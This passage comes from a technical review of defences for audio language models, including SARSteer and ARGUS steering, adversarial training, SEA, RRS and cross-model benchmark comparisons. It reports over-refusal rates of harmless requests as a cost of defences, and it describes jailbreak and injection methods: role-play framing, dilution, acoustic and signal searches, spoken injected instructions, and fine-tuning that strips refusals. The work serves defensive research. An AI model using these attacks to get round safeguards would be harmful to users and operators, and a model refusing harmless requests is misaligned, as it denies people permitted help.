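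The three other models refused less than 2 percent of safe questions, a large improvement on the AdaShield prompt, which made each of them refuse more than half. But attack success fell by only five questions out of 250 on Qwen3-Omni and ten on Voxtral-Mini, and the gap narrowed slightly on both. On Voxtral-Mini, the refused-minus-answered vector taken from speech lowered attack success further, to 26.8 percent, with the same share of safe questions refused (0.8 percent). *SARSteer* says only its method performs consistently well on the newer models, which is fair for over-refusal but overstates its safety results.

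The vector also works on questions unlike those used to build it. On AJailBench, which alters the sound of harmful requests, attack success fell from 48.8 to 18.0 percent on Qwen2-Audio and from 17.0 to 11.0 percent on Kimi-Audio. A test with accents, emphasis and laughter was uninformative because only three of 200 requests succeeded without a defence. When the developers applied SARSteer to Qwen2, a text model, attack success on written versions of the main test questions barely changed, going from 10.0 to 10.4 percent.

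SARSteer had little effect on general performance on AirBench, which doesn't measure over-refusal. Qwen2-Audio's score averaged 7.38 over five runs both with and without SARSteer, and Kimi-Audio's fell from 7.20 to 7.10.

Another language model judged whether attacks had succeeded. In a check of 500 answers, people disagreed with it on 46, and in 43 of those cases it had labelled a safe answer unsafe. Most of the published attack success rates are therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

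### Which parts of SARSteer matter

Skipping the step that removes safe directions had little effect on attack success but narrowed the gap between refusals of harmful and safe questions. This is good evidence that the step helps reduce over-refusal, at least on the main question set.

A second variant was meant to show that principal component analysis is necessary. It replaces the analysis with a simpler correction based on $\bar{h}$, the average safe activation:

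$$\hat{v}' = \hat{v} - \frac{\bar{h}^\top \hat{v}}{\|\hat{v}\|^2}\,\hat{v} = \left(1 - \frac{\bar{h}^\top \hat{v}}{\|\hat{v}\|^2}\right)\hat{v}$$

The result is a scalar multiple of $\hat{v}$, so this variant changes the strength of the steering, and possibly its sign, without removing any safe direction. It stopped far fewer attacks than the full method, but that doesn't show that principal component analysis is better than actually removing the average.

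The method's results barely changed when the developers varied the number of sample questions from 10 to 100 and the number of safe directions from 5 to 45. The strength $\alpha$ matters much more, since a higher value suppresses more harmful answers but eventually makes the model less useful. The default is 0.1, and choosing a value for each model might improve the weak results on Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral-Mini.

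SARSteer's results also depend on the wording of the refusal text. On Kimi-Audio, building the vector from AdaShield's long instruction instead of the default sentence cut attack success from 10.0 to 1.2 percent, but the gap also fell, from 77.6 to 38.4 points. A list of varied refusals left attack success at 16.4 percent, slightly above the undefended rate. SARSteer therefore has some of the same trade-off as the prompt used to build its vector.

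### ARGUS and instructions hidden in a recording

*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses steering against a different threat, indirect prompt injection. The user's request is harmless, but a recording that the model has to analyse contains a spoken instruction from an attacker, such as an order to recommend a web page. *ARGUS* steers the model towards following the user. Steering it towards refusal wouldn't help, since the attacker's instruction may itself be harmless.

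It trains simple classifiers, or probes, on activations. One probe checks whether the input contains an injected instruction, and the system steers only if it finds one. Another, with weights $w$ and bias $b$, gives a positive score $w^\top a + b$ when activation $a$ indicates that the model is following the attacker. For every token after the first, ARGUS moves the activation only as far as necessary to reach a safety margin $\tau$:

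$$a' = a - \alpha w, \qquad \alpha = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{w^\top a + b + \tau}{\|w\|^2}\right)$$

With a score of 3, a margin of 1 and $\|w\|^2 = 4$, $\alpha$ is 1 and the new score is −1. An activation with a score of −2 is past the margin, so ARGUS does not change it. SARSteer applies the same shift every time. ARGUS also uses a final probe, which replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker.

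Without a defense, Kimi-Audio correctly carried out the injected instruction in 12.6 percent of attacks. ARGUS cut this to zero. It also raised the share of user requests completed correctly from 45.6 to 58.0 percent on attacked recordings and kept it at 65.7 percent on clean ones. Adding noise also stopped every attack, but it cut the share on clean recordings to 41.0 percent. A defensive system prompt raised the attack success rate to 27.9 percent.

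The test was narrow because every attack told the model to print random strings. The injected speech in training and testing came from Microsoft's synthesiser, so the detector could have learned to recognise that kind of voice. The results also do not show that ARGUS would stop a user who makes a harmful request directly, because ARGUS strengthens obedience to the user.

### What each method requires

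All three methods need access to the model's internals, but their other requirements differ.

| Method | Data for preparation | Extra work for each request | Choices for each model | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT | Clean and attacked versions of recordings | Denoising and extra passes through the model | Encoder or language model; share of neurons | Three times normal inference, plus denoising |
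| SARSteer | 100 harmful and 100 matched safe questions | One vector addition per layer and token | New vectors; possibly the strength | 266 seconds, apparently for preparation |
| ARGUS | Labelled examples of injected and clean recordings | Probes and vector additions | Probes, layers, directions and strength | 4 milliseconds added per request |

SARSteer is the easiest of the three to set up. A developer needs no denoiser or attack audio, and probably needs only ten question pairs instead of 100. Its additions should take very little time during a conversation, although *SARSteer* does not report the delay per request. SPIRIT's extra passes would be much more noticeable in a voice assistant, and its denoiser could remove background sounds that the user wants the model to interpret.

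## Retraining the model: adversarial training and safety fine-tuning

A training-based defence changes the model's weights once and adds no extra step when the model runs, unlike steering and patching, which have to act on every request. The basic form is safety fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on harmful requests paired with refusals. Adversarial training does the same with requests that the developer has first altered using jailbreak attacks. Both methods need harmful audio examples, which are scarce, and both can teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

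### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training lowers the loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to give the desired answer, on recordings as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each recording that an attacker could make. For a recording $x$, a desired answer $y$ and perturbations $\delta$ no larger than $\epsilon$, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

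$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

If a model refuses a harmful recording with probability 0.9, the loss is 0.1, so ordinary training has little left to correct. If a tiny perturbation cuts that probability to 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and adversarial training adjusts the weights so that the model is likely to refuse the perturbed recording too. The inner search for these perturbations takes the most compute, because the developer has to attack every harmful example and repeat the attack as the weights change.

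Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, adapted this method to speech. Their inner search looks for the perturbation that makes a compliant answer $y_{\text{aff}}$ most likely. Each step moves every audio sample by $\alpha$ in the direction that helps the attacker:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\, y_{\text{aff}})\big)$$

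The weights then move, at learning rate $\eta$, to make a refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$ more likely on the attacked recording $x_{\text{adv}}$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}),\, y_{\text{ref}})$$

In the paper's summary formula, both steps lower the loss on the compliant answer, which would train the model to comply. This looks like a notation error, because the algorithm listed in the paper is the one described above.

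Alexos and colleagues dropped the attack's explicit limit $\epsilon$ on the perturbation because it was barely audible anyway, with less than a hundred-thousandth of the speech's energy. The step size and number of steps therefore limit the perturbation instead. With 50 steps of 0.001, no waveform sample can change by more than 0.05.

### How much adversarial training helped

Alexos and colleagues connected a Conformer speech encoder to FLAN-T5, an older Google language model, in versions with 800 million and 3 billion parameters. The models first learned to transcribe 960 hours of read speech and then to answer 160,000 harmless spoken questions. Adversarial training took another 100 epochs (passes through the data), alternating between harmless questions and 6,600 harmful ones (about four hours of synthetic speech). The researchers used LoRA, which learns a small correction to the weights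 instead of changing all of them. For comparison, they safety fine-tuned other copies on the same harmful recordings without perturbations.

They then attacked each finished model with white-box access, using 66 harmful questions kept out of training. This is an adaptive test, which SPIRIT's and SARSteer's developers never ran on their own defenses. The table gives the share of harmful answers when the attack ran for 50 steps with a step size of 0.001.

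| Training | 3 billion, no attack | 3 billion, attacked | 800 million, no attack | 800 million, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 40.9% | 87.9% | 51.6% | 95.5% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 3.0% | 51.5% | 14.7% | 92.4% |
| Adversarial training | 0.0% | 28.8% | 9.3% | 66.7% |

On the larger model, adversarial training produced 47 safe answers out of 66, compared with 32 for plain safety fine-tuning, a difference that chance alone would not easily produce. The relative improvement of up to 300 percent reported in the summary comes from the smaller model, where the number of safe answers rose from 5 to 22 and two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded.

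The true rates may be higher, because the language model that judged the answers caught only 65 percent of the ones people labelled unsafe. Dividing by 0.65, a crude correction, would raise 28.8 percent to about 44 percent. The same correction would put the rate for the model without safety training above 100 percent, so the judge's error rates can't have been the same for every model.

The amount of harmless data mattered as much as the method. The larger model gave harmful answers to 28.8 percent of attacks after training with all 160,000 harmless questions, but to 81.8 percent with 25,000. The latter result was far worse than that of plain safety fine-tuning with the full set. The smaller model did best with 50,000. These comparisons use the same 66 questions as the main results, so picking the best mix for each model slightly overstates how well the method works.

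The attack also did not clearly reach its limit. Most models stopped getting worse after 100 steps, but doubling the step size from 0.0005 to 0.001 still raised the attack success rate on the larger model from 22.7 to 28.8 percent. Adversarial training blocked more attacks than plain safety fine-tuning but did not make the successful ones much slower. On the larger model, they took 19 steps on average, compared with 17 after plain safety fine-tuning.

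Alexos and colleagues aimed to keep the models helpful but report neither a helpfulness score nor how often the models refused benign requests. They report that 86 percent of the larger model's answers were relevant, compared with 83 percent after plain safety fine-tuning, but those were answers to harmful questions with the attack applied. The test used the same attack as the training, so the results don't show how these models would handle role-play or a different kind of signal attack. *Rebellion* (2025) addresses noise attacks on audio reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, by training that reasoning to withstand noise.

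### SEA: synthetic vectors in place of recordings

Text datasets already contain thousands of harmful requests with suitable refusals, but comparable audio datasets are expensive to build. *SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for recordings. The language model receives only vectors, so training doesn't need audio that a person could understand, as long as the vectors convey the right harmful content to the model.

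SEA starts with a harmful written request. Another language model extracts the harmful phrase and replaces it with "this activity" or "this product". SEA then encodes a silent recording and treats the resulting vectors $E$ as adjustable numbers. With the audio model frozen, gradient descent changes $E$ until the model, when asked what activity the audio describes, gives the extracted phrase. A second question, about style, adds variety. With $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ for the two questions and their target answers, and $P$ for the projector, SEA minimises

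$$\mathcal{L}(E) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} \log p\big(y_k \mid x_k,\, P(E)\big)$$

Finally, safety training pairs $E$ with the rewritten request and a refusal. The harmful phrase is now only in the audio vectors, so the model has to use them to learn when to refuse.

Lu and colleagues applied this to Qwen2-Audio with 3,000 written examples, a third of them harmless. They tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the given answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour a preferred answer over a rejected one while staying close to the original model. As a control, they trained on the written examples alone. The table gives attack success rates in percent and, in the last column, the speech score on AirBench.

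| Training | Typed request | Spoken request | Spoken phrase, typed request | Same, with noise | AirBench speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 7.70 | 24.06 | 34.31 | 5.47 |
| Text, supervised | 5.05 | 4.82 | 21.40 | 16.45 | 5.58 |
| SEA, supervised | 3.31 | 2.24 | 1.73 | 1.77 | 4.87 |
| Text, preference | 6.58 | 4.85 | 18.87 | 35.56 | 5.58 |
| SEA, preference | 7.71 | 4.61 | 3.16 | 4.15 | 5.57 |

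When the whole request was spoken, preference training on text did about as well as SEA (4.85 percent against 4.61). This fits the evidence that plain refusals mostly carry over from text to speech. SEA did far better when the recording contained only the harmful phrase and a typed request referred to it. SEA's training examples have the same format, and they evidently taught the model to combine the two inputs. The results provide little evidence about other jailbreaks, because the only disturbance tested was three seconds of white noise before the phrase.

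Supervised SEA was the safest version, but it made the model less useful, lowering its scores for speech, music and other sounds. Preference training avoided this loss, and Lu and colleagues recommend it. Their main results don't include how often the model refuses benign requests, and AirBench can't substitute for that measurement.

### Why safety fine-tuning spills over to harmless requests

Research on text models offers two compatible explanations for over-refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to refuse in response to cues in the training requests, many of which are harmless. If many harmful examples ask for step-by-step instructions, for instance, the model may start refusing requests for instructions in general. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes over-refusal to training updates that make a model more likely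 to refuse both a harmful prompt and other prompts it processes in a similar way. While a small text model was learning to refuse, its probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10 percent.

Both accounts imply that training should include harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the developers of SALMONN-Guard, tested this on three generations of Qwen audio models in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*. They took 700 harmful questions from a text dataset, had GPT-4-Turbo change one to three words in each to make it harmless, and converted both sets to speech. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them.

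Their simplest training used only the first word of the answer, which was "I" (as in "I'm sorry") for harmful questions and the model's usual first word for harmless ones. Qwen2-Audio refused 10.11 percent of harmless test questions after training with matched pairs, compared with 16.63 percent after training with unrelated harmless questions. Across the three models, matching lowered this rate by an average of 6.19 percentage points but made them slightly less safe.

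Two other kinds of fine-tuning failed badly. Training Qwen2.5-Omni to imitate 1,400 complete answers from the text dataset raised its attack success rate from 10 to 34 percent on spoken questions with a typed instruction. Training the models to break off a harmful answer they had already begun made Qwen-Audio, the oldest of the three, refuse 85.49 percent of harmless questions.

### Moving harmful and harmless requests apart

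Yang and colleagues' own method, Reshaping Representation Space (RRS), trains on the model's final internal vector before the first word of the answer. The score for any first word is a weighted sum of that vector's entries. For the word "I", the score is $\sum_p w_p v_p$, where $w_p$ are the weights and $v_p$ are the entries. Raising this score makes a refusal more likely because refusals often begin with "I".

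RRS first measures which changes accompany a refusal. Let $V(b_n)$ be the vector for harmless question $b_n$, and $\tilde{V}(h_n)$ the vector for its harmful twin $h_n$ when a typed note tells the model to refuse. The average difference over the 700 pairs is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{700}\sum_{n=1}^{700}\big(\tilde{V}(h_n) - V(b_n)\big)$$

Some of this difference reflects the topic rather than the refusal. RRS therefore forms $\Delta^s$ by keeping only the entries with the largest contributions $w_p\Delta_p$ and setting the rest to zero. For example, if $\Delta = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $w = (0.3, -0.4, -0.2)$, the contributions are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1, so keeping the first two gives $\Delta^s = (2, -1, 0)$. Adding this to any vector raises the score for "I" by 1, and subtracting it lowers the score by 1.

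Training then moves the two groups in opposite directions from their original positions $V_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_n \big\|V_\theta(h_n) - V_0(h_n) - \Delta^s\big\|^2 + \sum_n \big\|V_\theta(b_n) - V_0(b_n) + \Delta^s\big\|^2 + \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

SARSteer also derives its vector from a typed refusal but adds the same vector to every request. RRS gives harmful and harmless requests opposite targets, so the model has to learn to tell them apart. The last term penalises large changes to the original weights $\theta_0$. Without it, Qwen2-Audio refused 9.14 percent of harmless questions instead of 2.06 percent.

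The table compares RRS with first-word training on the same matched pairs. All values except the AirBench score are percentages.

| Model and training | Attack success, speech with typed instruction | Attack success, speech only | Harmless questions refused | AirBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio, none | 56.65 | – | 1.14 | 6.03 |
| Qwen-Audio, first word | 7.60 | – | 7.83 | 5.56 |
| Qwen-Audio, RRS | 7.54 | – | 2.51 | 5.43 |
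| Qwen2-Audio, none | 28.11 | 6.17 | 1.31 | 6.86 |
| Qwen2-Audio, first word | 2.63 | 1.31 | 10.11 | 6.83 |
| Qwen2-Audio, RRS | 5.94 | 2.40 | 2.06 | 6.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, none | 10.00 | 8.63 | 1.66 | 5.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, first word | 2.23 | 1.54 | 6.17 | 5.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, RRS | 2.06 | 1.66 | 2.17 | 5.53 |

First-word training made Qwen2-Audio slightly safer than RRS did, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. If 100 of 10,000 spoken requests with a typed instruction are harmful, first-word training prevents about 25 harmful answers and adds 871 refusals of harmless requests, while RRS prevents about 22 and adds 74. For most products, RRS would be the better choice.

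However, the low refusal rates depend on an easy test. Undefended Qwen2-Audio refused only 1.31 percent of these harmless questions, compared with 21.6 percent of the closely matched safe questions in *SARSteer*. The two studies count refusals differently, but such a large gap suggests that few of the questions here were borderline. Yang and colleagues also chose how many entries to keep for each model after comparing results on the same test.

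"Attack success" here is measured on plain harmful questions. Yang and colleagues describe RRS as a remedy for weak basic safety and acknowledge that jailbreaks and optimised audio may still succeed. RRS could make jailbreaks harder, since many of them start from a model that is already reluctant to answer, but these results don't establish that.

### Training cost and run-time delay

| Method | Harmful training data | One-off cost | Benign refusals |
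|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 6,600 recordings | 100 epochs on eight graphics cards; time not reported | Not reported |
| SEA | 2,000 written requests | 12 seconds per synthetic example on one card; training time not reported | Not in the main results |
| RRS | 700 recordings | 35 minutes on two A100 cards | Up by 0.5 to 1.4 points |

Feng and colleagues, whose ten-model comparison omits this family of methods, object that fine-tuning requires a lot of compute and data. This criticism is fair for adversarial training, where 50 attack steps add about 50 gradient computations each time the model trains on a harmful recording. It hardly applies to RRS, and computing SEA's synthetic vectors for 3,000 examples would take about ten hours on a single consumer GPU.

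None of the three teams reports how much delay its defence adds to each request. There is little reason to expect any, because the retrained model does the same number of calculations as before, and a developer can merge a LoRA correction into the original weights. However, the developer has to check whether the defence still works after updating the model.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

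Companies often fine-tune open audio models on their own recordings, and Roh and colleagues show that this can remove refusals even when every recording is harmless. The study's main dataset, SD-QA, contains 6,083 spoken factual questions from speakers with 11 English accents. The researchers ranked the clips by how close their vectors were to those of harmful requests, then fine-tuned three models on the closest clips or on random ones. They measured closeness in three ways to find out which kind mattered: with each model's own encoder, by the meaning of the transcripts, and with an encoder sensitive to voice and recording conditions.

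The table gives the share of harmful answers to spoken AdvBench requests, before training and after training on a quarter of SD-QA.

| Model | Before | Random clips | Closest, own encoder | Closest in meaning | Closest in sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 5.38% | 58.08% | 87.12% | 34.62% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85% | 14.81% | 20.19% | 2.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19% | 30.09% | 9.42% | 23.46% |

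A developer couldn't find the damaging clips by reading them. For example, a question about when the polio vaccine was developed had one of the Whisper vectors closest to that of a harmful request, and the nearest such request was for help with hacking.

The damage did not increase steadily with the amount of data. With random clips, Kimi-Audio's rate was 5.38 percent after training on a quarter of the data, 2.88 percent after half, and 32.69 percent after three-quarters. These swings suggest that repeated runs could give quite different values. The 87.12 percent is also unusually high. On SafetyBench, a second set of harmful requests, the same training raised Kimi-Audio's rate only from 14.16 to 26.30 percent.

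Other harmless datasets had different effects. Training on spoken multiple-choice questions raised Kimi-Audio's AdvBench rate to as much as 71.15 percent but left Qwen2.5-Omni's below 2 percent. When Roh and colleagues trained two models on a dataset with written reasoning, the models' AdvBench results barely changed, possibly because the models detected the harm while reasoning.

Roh and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the encoder's output through a small network, Kimi-Audio combines two encoders, and Qwen2.5-Omni passes Whisper's vectors on almost unchanged. The results of training on transcripts instead of recordings support the idea that the audio's path through the model matters. For Audio Flamingo 3, transcripts of the questions closest in meaning lowered the rate to 2.12 percent, while the recordings raised it to 20.19 percent. For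 Qwen2.5-Omni, transcripts did more damage than recordings, with rates of 16.35 and 9.42 percent. Three models are too few to establish which part of the architecture is responsible. In addition, all the harmful test requests came from one speech synthesiser, so closeness in sound may partly mean closeness to that synthetic voice.

On a spoken reasoning test, Kimi-Audio's score fell by 5.3 percentage points and Audio Flamingo 3's by 4.0, while Qwen2.5-Omni's rose by 0.7, so the models didn't simply become worse at everything. A company that checked only ordinary performance could easily miss the loss of safety.

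### Which remedies worked

The first remedy was to train on the clips farthest from harmful requests. Audio Flamingo 3 became safer than before in every test. Kimi-Audio's AdvBench rate fell to between 0.19 and 3.27 percent when the researchers selected clips by meaning, but rose to 21.54 percent when they selected half the data by sound. Qwen2.5-Omni became less safe in 11 of 12 tests. The one apparent exception, on SafetyBench, is probably a copying error, because it repeats a percentage from AdvBench that doesn't correspond to a whole number of SafetyBench's 939 requests.

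Adding background noise to the training clips helped in a small exploratory test on Kimi-Audio. Café noise cut the 87.12 percent rate to 0.96 percent, and traffic noise cut it to 18.46 percent. Two kinds of noise on one model aren't enough to recommend this in general.

A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests was the most consistent remedy. It reduced harmful response rates on AdvBench from between 24 and 66 percent to at most 0.58 percent, and rates on SafetyBench to at most 5.92 percent. Roh and colleagues say they used the most vulnerable versions of the three models, but their own results include a more vulnerable version of each. They tested the prompt against plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, and did not report how often it made the models refuse benign requests. Other defensive prompts have made audio models refuse more than half of safe requests, so an operator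 would need to measure this refusal rate before relying on the prompt.

### What this means for a defence stored in weights

RRS and adversarial training put their protection in the part of the model that later fine-tuning changes, so fine-tuning probably weakens it. Nobody has tested this on models defended with RRS, SEA or adversarial training. Roh and colleagues studied only refusals inherited from text training. Refusals trained directly on audio could last longer, especially if the developer mixes the safety examples into every later round of fine-tuning.

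A guard with its own encoder, such as VoiceShield, keeps its error rate when the protected model changes. But OmniGuard (Verma et al.), ALMGuard and SARSteer are each fitted to a particular set of weights and might need recalculating after an update.

Anyone who downloads an open model can also remove its refusals on purpose. Roh and colleagues cite earlier work that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter text model for less than $200. Training-based defences can therefore protect a service whose operator controls the weights, but they can't stop someone who has a copy of the model from removing them.

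## Defences compared under the same conditions

Two studies each tested several defences against the same attacks, with the same models and judge. Feng and colleagues compared an input guard with a defensive prompt on ten open models. *JALMBench*, in its ICLR 2026 version, compared three defensive prompts and two output filters on twelve models, two of them commercial. Neither study tested audio filtering, steering, patching or retraining. *AEGIS* includes a smaller comparison that covers several of those methods, but only on Qwen2-Audio, and the developers of a competing defence ran it.

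### One guard and one prompt on ten models

Feng and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a text benchmark, and converted them to speech. They tested each harmful request in its plain form and under five attacks: a literal text jailbreak read aloud, a role-play or fictional framing, dilution among harmless requests, and two best-of-20 searches, one over acoustic changes and one over signal changes. The guard was VoiceShield, which classifies the output of a speech encoder without a transcript. In the prompt, they told the models to refuse practical help with harmful acts and to answer harmless requests normally, even on sensitive subjects.

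The table gives attack success rates averaged over the ten models. The last two columns give the number of extra refusals of harmless requests for each harmful answer prevented.

| | No defence | VoiceShield | Prompt | Extra refusals per prevented success, VoiceShield | Same, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Literal jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0.8 | 2.8 |
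| Role-play or fiction | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Dilution | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Acoustic, best of 20 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Signal, best of 20 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Average of the six rows above | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% | – | – |

The published averages include the plain requests, which no attacker had altered. Over the five attacks alone, the success rates are 28.0 percent without a defence, 19.0 percent with the guard and 7.7 percent with the prompt.

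### The price in refused requests

The exchange rates in the table assume equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Let $A$ be the attack success rate and $B$ the benign refusal rate, with subscript 0 for the undefended models and $d$ for the defended ones. The number of extra refusals per prevented success is

$$\frac{B_d - B_0}{A_0 - A_d}$$

The guard raises the refusal rate by $(30.7 - 17.1)/(24.5 - 16.5) = 1.7$ points for each point it takes off the attack success rate. The prompt raises it by $(46.1 - 17.1)/(24.5 - 6.4) = 1.6$ points. The two defences therefore add about the same number of refusals per prevented success, but the prompt prevents more than twice as many successes. The guard has the lower refusal rate only because it prevents fewer attacks, so comparing refusal rates alone would be misleading.

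If only one request in 100 is an attack, the exchange rates rise to about 168 for the guard and 159 for the prompt.

The defences would add fewer refusals in everyday use than in this test, because the test's harmless requests touch on sensitive subjects. One asks for a joke letter telling a friend that they have won the lottery. If only one in ten of a service's harmless requests were this sensitive and the defences never refused the others, the guard would add 1.4 refusals per 100 harmless requests and the prompt would add 2.9. Nobody has measured the share of sensitive requests for a voice product, so an operator would have to estimate it from its own traffic.

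The prompt listed educational, historical, fictional and defensive requests as ones to answer, yet the models still refused nearly half of the harmless set. Such an instruction evidently isn't enough to prevent unnecessary refusals.

### What VoiceShield was detecting

VoiceShield nearly eliminated literal jailbreaks but had little effect on the acoustic search. Feng and colleagues conclude that the guard handles clearly malicious speech well but fails when an attacker searches through different voices. Their other results suggest a less favourable explanation.

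The delay measurements imply that VoiceShield blocked 40 of the 200 plainly spoken requests. All ten models received the same recordings, so the guard should have blocked the same requests for each. With the guard, the number of harmless requests refused rose from 1 to 14 for Voxtral-Small and from 6 to 23 for Audio Flamingo 3. The guard therefore probably blocked about 15 harmless requests and 25 harmful ones. VoiceShield was far more accurate in its developers' test.

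The most likely reason is the training data. VoiceShield was trained on attacks on voice agents, including attempts to override an agent's instructions, and literal jailbreaks contain the same kind of language, while plain requests for dangerous information don't. The guard seems to have detected jailbreak wording much better than harmful subjects, so it let most plain requests through to the models, which refused nearly all of them.

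VoiceShield's failure in the acoustic search may be due more to unfamiliar languages than to unfamiliar voices. Its training clips were all in English, but the search varied language along with accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, and 1,717 of the 2,000 recordings were in other languages. In the signal search, where every recording was in English, the guard prevented 15 percent of the successes, compared with 4 percent in the acoustic search. A guard trained on several languages might do much better.

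No single accent or emotion explained the acoustic attack's success against the models. At 20 tries, the successful recordings were spread over many languages and speaking styles. Feng and colleagues caution that each feature's share of the successes doesn't measure its effect, partly because the first try was always the plain recording. Still, the spread makes it unlikely that training a model on one neglected accent would fix the problem.

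### Differences between models

Averages over ten models conceal large differences. The table gives average attack success, including plain requests, and benign refusals for each model, in percent.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Guard | Prompt | Benign refusals: no defence | Guard | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.0 | 19.5 | 1.0 | 6 | 23 | 53 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 9.7 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 18 | 29 | 52 |
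| Fun-Audio-Chat | 17.7 | 12.5 | 4.3 | 14 | 26 | 26 |
| MiDashengLM | 32.0 | 21.3 | 10.7 | 5 | 22 | 14 |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 56 | 73 | 75 |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 27.0 | 19.8 | 2.0 | 12 | 25 | 59 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 18.0 | 15.3 | 1.7 | 24 | 33 | 62 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 13.7 | 8.3 | 3.7 | 25 | 37 | 40 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 41.5 | 26.2 | 18.3 | 10 | 25 | 29 |
| Voxtral-Small | 54.0 | 31.3 | 17.2 | 1 | 14 | 51 |

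On MiDashengLM, attacks succeeded half as often with the prompt as with the guard, and the prompt caused fewer refusals. On Fun-Audio-Chat, the two defences caused the same number of refusals, but the prompt stopped far more attacks. On MOSS-Audio-4B, the guard was slightly better on both measures, though neither defence makes much sense for a model that already refuses more than half of harmless requests and rarely complies with harmful ones.

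The choice of defence is hardest for Voxtral-Small. The guard cut average attack success by 22.7 points but added 13 refusals per 100 harmless requests. Switching from the guard to the prompt would cut attack success by another 14.1 points but add another 37 refusals per 100. An operator might reasonably use the guard but not switch to the prompt.

In a few cases, the prompt made attacks more successful. It raised the success rate of the acoustic search from 12 to 22 percent on MOSS-Audio-4B, and that of diluted requests from 39 to 50 percent on Voxtral-Small. Some success rates also rose by one or two points with VoiceShield in place. A guard can only block requests, so these smaller increases give a rough idea of the random variation between runs. Increases of 10 and 11 points are well beyond that, but they could be smaller on another set of 100 requests, particularly since they are the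 two largest increases among 60 combinations of model and request type.

The two Voxtral models don't accept a system prompt, so Feng and colleagues put the defensive text in the user's turn. This placement could weaken the defence, but it can't alone explain the increase on Voxtral-Small, because the success rate of diluted requests fell from 45 to 21 percent on Voxtral-Mini with the same placement.

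### What the delay figures measure

The table leaves out the judge's time, which Feng and colleagues include in their published totals. The number of requests in each average is in brackets.

| Requests | No defence | VoiceShield | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by every model | 2.15 s (59) | 1.30 s (87) | 1.82 s (100) |
| Answered by every model | 5.35 s (23) | 5.90 s (14) | 4.05 s (2) |

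The time for answered requests rose by 0.55 seconds with VoiceShield. The guard accounts for 0.136 seconds, about a quarter of the increase. The rest comes from the models, which wrote longer answers on average to the 14 requests answered with VoiceShield than to the 23 answered without a defence.

Of the 87 rejected requests, the guard itself blocked 40. A blocked request takes 0.136 seconds instead of about 2.15, so VoiceShield speeds up a service on average only if it blocks more than about 6 percent of all requests. A service with mostly harmless traffic would be slightly slower, unless the guard wrongly blocked many harmless requests, which would save time without benefiting users.

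The prompt shortened refusals from an average of 78 tokens to 52, which explains why the rejected requests took less time. Its apparent advantage on answered requests is meaningless, because it rests on the only two requests that all ten models still answered, and those two may have needed short answers.

Feng and colleagues also timed the attacks on undefended models. Role-play and fiction took 11.9 seconds per request, including the time to rewrite the request and synthesise the speech. The acoustic search took 74.8 seconds for a success rate only eight points higher. They therefore consider role-play the more practical threat. However, 75 seconds of computing is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. The 20 similar requests may matter more, because an operator who monitors accounts could notice them.

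### JALMBench: prompts against output filters

*JALMBench* tested defences on 246 harmful requests, both spoken plainly and under eight attacks. Three of the defences are prompts: AdaShield, FSD and a general safety prompt from JailbreakBench. Two are filters: LlamaGuard 3 and Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service. Both filters check only the text of the model's answer, because automatic transcripts of the altered recordings were too unreliable to screen.

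Three of the attacks try each request many times. One uses 40 persuasive versions of the request, another uses 600 altered recordings, and the third, AdvWave, has another language model keep rewriting the request. This AdvWave is a black-box attack, unlike the attack of the same name in the ALMGuard tests, which optimises the audio signal. The table gives average attack success over the twelve models. Accuracy is the share of 455 spoken multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly.

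| Defence | Plain requests | Five other attacks | 40 persuasive versions | 600 altered recordings | AdvWave | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
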